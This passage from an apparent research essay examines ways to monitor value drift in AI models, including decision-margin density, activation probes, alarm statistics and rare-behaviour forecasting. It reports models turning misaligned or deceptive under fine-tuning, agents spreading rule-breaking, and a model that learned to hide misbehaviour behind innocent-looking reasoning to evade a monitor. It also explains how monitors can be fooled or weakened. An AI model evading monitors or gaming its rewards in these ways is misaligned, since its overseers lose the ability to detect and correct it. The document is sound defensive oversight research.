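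Internal drift built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, but levelled off within ten steps with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's parameters. A monitor that first measured a fully fine-tuned model at step ten would have recorded almost the whole change in that first measurement. At the original alarm threshold, the monitor also missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints in fully fine-tuned models.

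The monitor needed examples of dangerous training to learn from. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all the harmful-advice data and a dataset about extreme sports, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also missed every dangerous checkpoint in a larger Qwen model. After they recalibrated the monitor, it missed 16%. A margin monitor wouldn't need a trained predictor, but its operators would still have to choose an alarm threshold without knowing how their system drifts.

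### Signals before and after the onset

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a longer interval between internal change and measured misbehaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active in text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in fine-tuned versions, so the feature helps cause the behaviour.

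Wang and colleagues then trained models on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

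This is the strongest evidence that internal change can be measurable before bad behaviour is. But the interval is again between separate models. A test of 44 prompts can also miss rare misbehaviour, so a score of 0% doesn't prove that behaviour hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and an operator watching for an unknown kind of drift wouldn't know which feature to monitor.

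Kaplan's readings were less sensitive to small amounts of bad data than the toxic persona feature was. When 7.5% of the training data was harmful advice, the readings for power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility had moved by at most 1% of their full shift. The harmlessness reading had moved by 23%, but it was the noisiest. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't contradict each other, but a signal at 5% bad data may be specific to the toxic persona feature.

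Other internal signals did not mark the onset of misbehaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They measured the size of the training updates and how sharply the added parameters changed direction. An earlier study had reported an abrupt change in direction that coincided with misalignment. Rao and colleagues found a spike at about step 200, but it didn't correspond to any change in misbehaviour and didn't recur in later phases. The parameters kept changing direction whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

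Rao and colleagues measured changes in the parameters generally, while Nghiem and colleagues measured movement in directions related to alignment and fitted their alarm to known cases. The null result therefore doesn't refute trait-based monitoring, but it shows that an abrupt change during training can be unrelated to values and that a signal found in one experiment may not appear in another.

Rao and colleagues also found that answer length had made an early result misleading. About 40 safe examples had seemed to undo the misalignment almost completely and protect the model against further harmful training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, they could misalign the model again. A monitor could likewise respond to a change in length or style that accompanies a change in values.

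Schreiber and Goldstein's results from May 2026 suggest that misbehaviour can appear late and suddenly in training. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at intervals during roughly 40 training steps. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task, and then grew sharply. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, when the models had learned an average of 93% of the task.

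During the flat period before the rise, the model's preferences may have been shifting without yet affecting its sampled answers, in which case monitoring decision margins could have given warning. Or they may have stayed the same until the model had nearly mastered the task. Schreiber and Goldstein scored finished answers, so their results can't show which happened. They suggest a simpler precaution, which is to stop fine-tuning once the model has almost learned the task. In five of the seven runs, this would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

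### Answer margins during fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing margin monitoring. Nadaf prepared length-matched pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to questions unrelated to the training data. The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, so it rises as the model moves towards misalignment. Nadaf measured it at six checkpoints while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, once on insecure code and once on the same code presented as educational.

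Margins shifted during training, and Nadaf could forecast from the first training step alone which questions' margins would move most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was about as steep at step 20 as at step 375, which suggests that much of the movement happened early.

However, the margin rose on average in both versions, including the educational control. According to Nadaf, the forecast mostly captured how easily each question's margin could move, regardless of the training data. The first step on insecure code pushed the margin only about 7% harder than the first step on educational code. Ordinary chat data pushed slightly harder towards misalignment than insecure code did.

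The original model gave no misaligned answers in the test. After training, the insecure-code versions gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. The educational versions were supposed to be the control, but they had become somewhat misaligned too, so their rising margin may not have been a false alarm. The comparison uses answers from the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the margin moved before the answers changed.

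Nadaf's measurements also differ from those in the proposal. He averaged the margins instead of counting how many were near zero, and he measured the probabilities of whole answers written in advance, which a model may be unlikely to produce in either case. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a similar margin and warns that it doesn't directly estimate how often a model generates misaligned answers.

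*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) comes closer to the reasoning behind the proposal. Its researchers tracked a small Qwen model's probability of refusing a harmful prompt, a normal prompt and one that only looked harmful while they trained it to refuse dangerous requests. They interpret a rise in this probability as a sign of fragility, because a model that still answers may need only a small further disturbance to refuse. They found tendencies to refuse harmless prompts early in training. But three prompts can only illustrate the idea, and the researchers didn't test how long before a refusal the probability began to rise.

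Other studies take suitable measurements, but only before and after training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, and calculates how often it picks the misaligned option. A shift counts only if it is consistent across questions and larger than harmless fine-tuning produces. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) trained models on texts about animal welfare and reported how often the models preferred the pro-welfare answer and the average margin in its favour. Repeating either test at checkpoints throughout training, and counting the answers near a tie, would provide the missing evidence on whether warning comes before misbehaviour.

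*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured something very similar to margin density, the share of moral choices to which a model gave a probability between 40% and 60%, and then changed the context of the dilemmas. Models with more choices in this range generally flipped more often. However, two models built on the same base as Mistral-7B-Instruct had fewer close choices than it did but flipped more often, so an operator comparing margin density would have wrongly considered them more stable. The study changed the prompts while keeping the models fixed, so it doesn't show whether close choices become more common before drift flips them.

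### Ordinary fine-tuning

Deliberately harmful data makes drift easy to study, but most businesses fine-tune models on ordinary tasks. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 121 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model and 92 of one Gemma model, including some trained on tasks that weren't necessarily harmful. Shifts in alignment were common but varied greatly in size and direction. In many categories, the variation between versions was larger than the average shift. Such shifts could easily cancel out in a total, as when the sales assistant becomes pushier about phones and more scrupulous about insurance.

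*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a clearer pattern in refusals. It measured how well a fixed probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, could separate harmful requests from harmless ones just before the model began to answer. The more a fine-tuned version complied with harmful requests, the weaker this separation was, with a rank correlation of −0.87. In nine versions that complied only 2 to 10 points more often than before, roughly half of the separation was gone.

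Five Gemma versions retained only 42% to 50% of the distinction, although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points. A large internal change can therefore accompany a small change in behaviour, which is encouraging for early warning. But versions of another model retained more of the distinction, 57% to 76%, even though their compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points, so an alarm threshold set on one model could fail on another. Comparing finished versions also doesn't show which change came first.

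*RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked a Llama model during training on ten harmful examples. The model's internal refusal signal weakened rapidly at the same time as successful attacks increased, so monitoring the signal would have confirmed the problem but given little advance warning.

### Drift through memory and experience

Some systems change during use because they store memories, rewrite their own instructions or learn from past tasks. The model's parameters can stay the same throughout, as *Agent Drift* (2026) emphasises, so operators who test only the underlying model would miss the change. They would have to run the probe set on a copy of the whole system, including its current memory, so that the probes aren't stored in the memory of the system in use.

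The evidence on whether such drift is gradual is mixed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as building up over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing unusual at any single step. Its estimate of the speed comes from simulations by Lam and colleagues, in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real experiences may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

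Experiments with actual agents suggest that drift can be faster. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) let agents learn from repeated interactions in which breaking a rule could be rewarded. Initially aligned models quickly converged on unaligned behaviour, and rule-breaking spread through groups of agents by imitation. Similarly, the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested became far less safe after it learned that refunds earned good ratings.

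*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence against gradual change. The study gave agents biased memories, then counted how many settings in the agents' tool calls flipped to a worse value. A small share of biased memories could cause nearly as much drift as a full set. If a few memories are enough, an agent could change from safe to unsafe within a few conversations, and a monthly probe would be unlikely to catch the change in progress.

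Exposure to bad examples doesn't always change a system. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each probe, written as if the original Qwen model had given the answers. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest score stayed within one point of its score with correct examples, and it gave no harmful medical advice. However, it failed to finish answering 55 of 790 probes, compared with none when the examples were correct. Operators could easily record such failures, but could infer from them only that something had disturbed the system.

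*MicroVerse* (2026) has a better design for studying timing. It simulates agents that can revise a written profile of their values and moral boundaries, and saves the profile at fixed intervals whether or not it has changed. In a pilot, the agents added 111 boundaries, of which 27 concerned self-deception. But the study measures what agents write about themselves, and Tallam's experiment showed that behaviour can stay changed after someone restores the original self-description. Adding a fixed set of choices at each interval would show whether the agents' decision margins narrow before their choices flip.

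Evidence from commercial systems is even sparser. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Two measurements are too few to show whether the change was gradual or came in a single update.

### From training steps to days

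Lead time depends on the distance left to a limit and the speed of drift. These experiments provide some information about the distance, but almost none about how fast a deployed system would drift.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the interval between 5% and 25% bad health advice in the training data would give an operator months of warning only if the data became contaminated slowly and the operator retrained the model many times along the way. An operator that fine-tuned once on a dataset in which half the answers were bad would pass through the whole interval in a single run.

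Training steps can go by very quickly. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs had about 40 steps, and Nghiem and colleagues measured their models over about 120. An alarm ten steps early would be useful to software that automatically pauses training and keeps the last safe checkpoint, but not to a committee that meets weekly or a firm that receives only the finished model.

For systems that learn during use, the number of interactions is a better basis for an estimate. If the simulated figure of 1,000 interactions were correct, a sales assistant with one shared memory and 500 customers a day would diverge within two days, before the first weekly probe. An agent that handles 20 tasks a week would take almost a year, and weekly probes would measure it about 50 times before then.

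## A monitoring scheme worked through, compared with its alternatives

Suppose a firm runs the sales assistant on its own servers and wants to monitor the assistant's decision margins. It sorts the assistant's decisions into types, such as phone plans and insurance, and builds a probe set for each type, with matched neutral probes. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to monitor each type separately. It tested 15 dimensions of alignment in models adapted to new tasks and found uneven drift, with safety, factual accuracy and controllability often among the worst affected.

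Before release, the firm runs the probe set several times on the unchanged model to measure the noise floor. If a gap typically varies by 0.3 between runs, a band from −1 to 1 extends just over three times that far on each side of zero, so noise alone will rarely move a clear-cut decision into the middle of the band. During a reference period after release, the firm records the signed gap, type and date of every live decision and calculates the normal margin density for each type.

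From then on, the firm keeps a moving average of margin density on live traffic. It also runs the probe set every week and after every known change, and compares each case's gap with its earlier gap. If the live average crosses an alarm line, the firm uses the probes to look for the cause, and people review the cases whose gaps changed.

### The alarm in numbers

Say that 1% of phone-plan decisions were close during the reference period. The firm uses MD3's moving average with N at 1,000, so each new decision has a weight of 0.001. Even if the assistant never changes, the average will wander, because some weeks bring more borderline customers than others. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes, gives the formula for the size of this wandering. For a share p and a weight w, it becomes

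standard deviation = √( w / (2 − w) × p(1 − p) )

With w at 0.001 and p at 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points, so an alarm line three standard deviations above the reference is at 1.67%. A matching line at 0.33% would catch falls, which can also accompany drift.

Now suppose the true density jumps to 2.27%. After t decisions, the expected average is

1% + 1.27% × (1 − 0.999ᵗ)

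which reaches 1.67% after about 750 decisions. By then the firm has recorded about 17 close decisions, when it would normally have recorded seven or eight. If the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their mean has fallen from about 3.3 to 3, and only about one of those 750 choices has gone the other way. Chance can move the crossing by several hundred decisions in either direction. If density climbs gradually instead of jumping, the average lags about 1,000 decisions behind it.

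The length of the window determines which changes the firm can detect:

| Window (N) | Standard deviation (points) | Alarm line | Decisions to cross after a rise to 2.27% | Decisions to cross after a rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.45 | 2.34% | expected average never crosses | expected average never crosses |
| 500 | 0.31 | 1.94% | 680 | expected average never crosses |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 1.67% | 750 | expected average never crosses |
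| 4,000 | 0.11 | 1.33% | 1,220 | 4,400 |

Running a long and a short window side by side would cover both kinds of rise but cause more false alarms. An assistant with 500 customers a day makes 750 decisions in a day and a half. An agent with 20 tasks a week would need almost nine months, so the live average is nearly useless for such a system and monitoring has to rely on the probe set.

The reference density is itself an estimate, with a standard error of 0.1 points if the firm measured it on 10,000 decisions. If the estimate were 0.2 points too low, the alarm line would be less than two standard deviations above the true density, and false alarms would become frequent.

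### Fifty decision types at once

Engineers measure how often a chart like this gives false alarms by its average run length, which is the average number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed. The SAS documentation page *EWMACHART Statement* includes a table for choosing a limit that produces the desired run length.

For the 1.67% line, the average run length between false alarms is roughly 45,000 decisions. At 1,000 decisions a week, that is about one false alarm every 45 weeks for a single decision type, but about one a week if the firm watches fifty types. Checking the averages only on Mondays would cut this to about nine a year, because most chance crossings of the line end before the next check. This is more than the three or four a year that a bell curve would predict, because counts of rare events are skewed and clusters of close decisions are more common than the curve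 implies.

Raising the line to four standard deviations, or 1.89%, lengthens the average run between false alarms to roughly 370,000 decisions, or about seven weeks, even with continuous checking. The expected time to detect a rise to 2.27% grows from 750 decisions to about 1,200, but that delay seems worth accepting for fewer false alarms. A fresh run of the probe set confirms an alarm better than waiting to see whether the average stays above the line, because successive readings share most of their data.

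It also helps to count how many of the fifty types exceed a lower threshold of two standard deviations above their references. One or two will do so by chance at any moment. If ten do, a single change, such as a model update, probably affected them all.

Adding signals multiplies the alarms again. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moderating toxic comments that tracks seven measures, including the classifier's average uncertainty. The system responds if any one measure crosses its threshold, because each picks up a different kind of failure. But tracking seven measures for each of fifty decision types would require 350 thresholds, and setting them at three standard deviations could produce about one false alarm a day.

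Sethi and Kantardzic warn that frequent false alarms make the experts who check them lose trust in the detector. They add that an adversary can exploit an overly reactive system to run up its owner's labelling costs. Somebody could do this to the sales assistant by sending it borderline cases.

### People in place of labels

MD3's check against correct labels isn't possible here, so people have to judge whether the cases that moved have moved for the worse.

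Suppose the gaps on 60 probe cases have changed by more than the noise floor. Reviewers read each case with the two options in random order and pick the option that treats the customer better. They don't see what the assistant chose or which way the gap moved, because a reviewer who knows an alarm has gone off may look for trouble. If the movement had nothing to do with quality, we would expect 30 of the 60 gaps to move away from the option the reviewers preferred. A count of 45 would be nearly four standard deviations above that.

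An AI judge could do much of this work if people check it first. Kaplan tested an automatic classifier this way on 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all of them and Kaplan labelled some, both without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier agreed with these reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. Kaplan had also excluded any question whose aligned answer a reasonable reviewer might dispute. A monitor for close calls can't exclude these questions, because disputed cases are probably among the closest, and agreement on them is likely to be lower. If the reviewers split evenly, someone responsible for the product has to decide what the assistant should do.

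The reviewers may also find that the cases moved for the better. If the assistant had undervalued customers' interests and an update is correcting this, its decisions pass through the same band before they reverse. The firm can then accept the change and set a new reference for the live average, but it should keep the original gaps so that a series of small accepted changes can't add up to a large one unnoticed.

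### Referrals as a measure of margin density

A system that refers close calls to a person already counts them. If the assistant refers a customer whenever its preferred option has a probability below 73%, which corresponds to a gap of 1, its referral rate is the margin density for a band from −1 to 1. With 500 customers a day, a rise in that rate from 1% to 2.27% would increase referrals from five a day to about 11, and the staff who handle them would probably notice without a chart.

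Referrals have two other advantages. A person decides each case, so a close call that would have flipped does no harm. Referrals also provide a steady supply of human judgments on close calls. If staff increasingly overrule the option the assistant was leaning towards, that is evidence that its close calls are going the wrong way.

The referral rate is easy to misread, though. If a manager lowers the threshold because staff are overworked, referrals will fall even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the assistant itself decides when to refer, for example based on its stated confidence, drift may also change how it decides. An assistant that has come to value sales more could refer fewer customers, and the falling rate would look like an improvement.

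### Counting changed answers and reading activations

The simplest alternative is to run the probe set and count the answers that have changed. This needs only the system's text output, so it works with any rented model. It misses movement that hasn't yet changed an answer, unless the system samples its answers and the operators run enough cases to see the frequencies shift. When a model's answers varied a lot, the smallest fall that Kaplan's 30 questions could detect was 6.5 to 11 points, and halving that threshold takes four times as many questions.

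Customers of a commercial provider can't read a model's activations, its internal state. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 48 fine-tuning runs, and each check then took only 115 prompts. Its alarms mostly came no earlier than the misbehaviour, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, even after recalibration. Model updates can also make activation monitors unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that the damage is partly predictable, so operators with a limited budget can recheck the monitors at greatest risk first.

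### Forecasting rare behaviours

Another approach is to estimate the probability of bad outputs too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this because companies test models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy them on billions. A query that produces no bad output in one attempt still has some probability of producing one, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

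Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

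The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 1%. This tenfold step towards rarer queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, each of the next two tenfold steps does the same, so the probability would be 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

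Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Other forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the test had. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

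Their experiment on misaligned actions is closer to margin monitoring. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability here is the chance of choosing the misaligned option. It is the logit gap in another form, with 50% marking a tie. Using only tests in which no prompt had passed 50%, they forecast what share of prompts would pass it. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten, while the bell-curve method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

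A band from −1 to 1 would ignore most of what this method uses. A 1% chance of the misaligned option corresponds to a gap of 4.6, which is far outside the band, but the method uses such cases if they are among the worst in the test. Wu and Hilton (2024) give another reason to look at the extremes in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. In small models, they fitted a bell curve to the difference between a rare token's logit and the highest logit, and used it to estimate how often the rare token's logit would be the highest. This did barely better than giving every token the same estimate. So the bell curves used to illustrate the sales assistant are a poor basis for predicting its rarest flips.

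Jones and colleagues suggest that operators could track the highest elicitation probability during deployment to see how close a model is to an undesired behaviour and forecast how much longer it can run at low risk. They didn't test this. Their forecasts assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries and that only the number of queries grows. Value drift would change the model too, so operators would have to refit the line repeatedly, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries were in the test.

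Measuring elicitation probabilities for free text is expensive, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal state to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

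estimate = (1/k) × Σ (probability of the answer in the original model / probability in the altered model) × h

Here k is the number of samples, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 500 samples are harmful and the original model would produce those answers, on average, 1/4,000 as often. The estimate is then one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Across tests that included flattery and made-up facts, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

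These estimates also show that a probe set with one wording per case can understate the risk. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a less than one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19%. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst-case risk on unseen queries from estimates on 30% of the reworded set. Their method requires the model's weights, and they tested it only on single-turn answers from models that don't reason before answering.

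| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin density | Logits, or many repeated runs | Very little per decision with logits; people's time after alarms | Jumps across the band, movements that cancel, choices settled during reasoning |
| Changed answers on probes | Text only | Regular runs of the probe set | Movement that hasn't changed an answer |
| Activations | The model's internal state | Calibration on many fine-tuning runs | Kinds of drift unlike those in the calibration |
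| Rare bad outputs | Log-probabilities or many samples; model weights for the cheaper method | Hundreds to thousands of test queries | Behaviour nobody has defined as bad, and queries unlike those in the test |

Margin density can reveal a general shift in ordinary choices without anyone deciding beforehand which option is bad, but rare-output estimates are better when one specific act would be a disaster.

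### Training a model to lower the alarm

Developers who respond to a rise in margin density by training the model until the density falls may hide the drift without correcting it. The easiest way to lower margin density is to make the model more decisive about everything. Suppose drift has lowered the assistant's mean gap to 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and training then doubles every gap. Margin density falls from 2.27% to 0.6%, which is below the original 1% but still above the lower alarm line. The assistant's choices and its weight on revenue stay the same. Training that pushes each close choice further in the direction it already leans would do more harm, because it would make the choices that have already flipped harder to reverse.

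Experiments that reward models for certainty produce a similar result. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), such training cut a measure of uncertainty from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 without improving problem-solving. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer, because short answers earned higher certainty scores. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that models trained only to be more confident became more accurate on mathematics and science questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Rewarding confidence can help while a model's confident answers tend to be correct, but optimisation can weaken that link. We have little reason to expect the link to hold for the choices that matter in a model whose values have drifted.

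Training can also widen gaps unintentionally. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, systematically raises its confidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that training a model on its own text changes the overall sharpness of its probabilities far more than what it knows. An ordinary update could therefore lower margin density and hide drift that occurs at the same time, which is another reason to compare value probes with neutral ones.

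The usual reply is to keep the measure out of training. Kaplan cites an experiment that shows the risk of including it. Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor reading its written reasoning caught it misbehaving, and the model learned to misbehave while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

More encouragingly, Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that after they trained models against classifiers that read the models' internal states, fitting new classifiers restored most of the ability to detect toxicity. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) likewise found that a new classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before training. But margin density has no such classifier to refit. It is computed directly from the output scores, and once training has stretched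 them, a new band can correct for the change in scale but can't restore the old values.

Nadaf notes that a log-probability margin is differentiable, so developers can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect it. Wu and Hilton suggest using such a property to make a specific bad output less likely. Training towards a better choice in this way rewards moving the margin in a chosen direction, whereas training to lower margin density rewards moving it away from zero in either direction.

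The measure can influence training even if it is left out of the reward. If developers pick the version with the lowest density from ten equally drifted candidates, noise alone will put its reading about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value on average, or 0.34 points with the noise in the worked example. The firm should keep a second probe set that the developers never see. If it adds reviewers' verdicts on probe cases to the training data, as it reasonably might after an alarm, it has to remove those cases from the probe set, because the model's gaps on them will no longer represent its gaps on similar cases.
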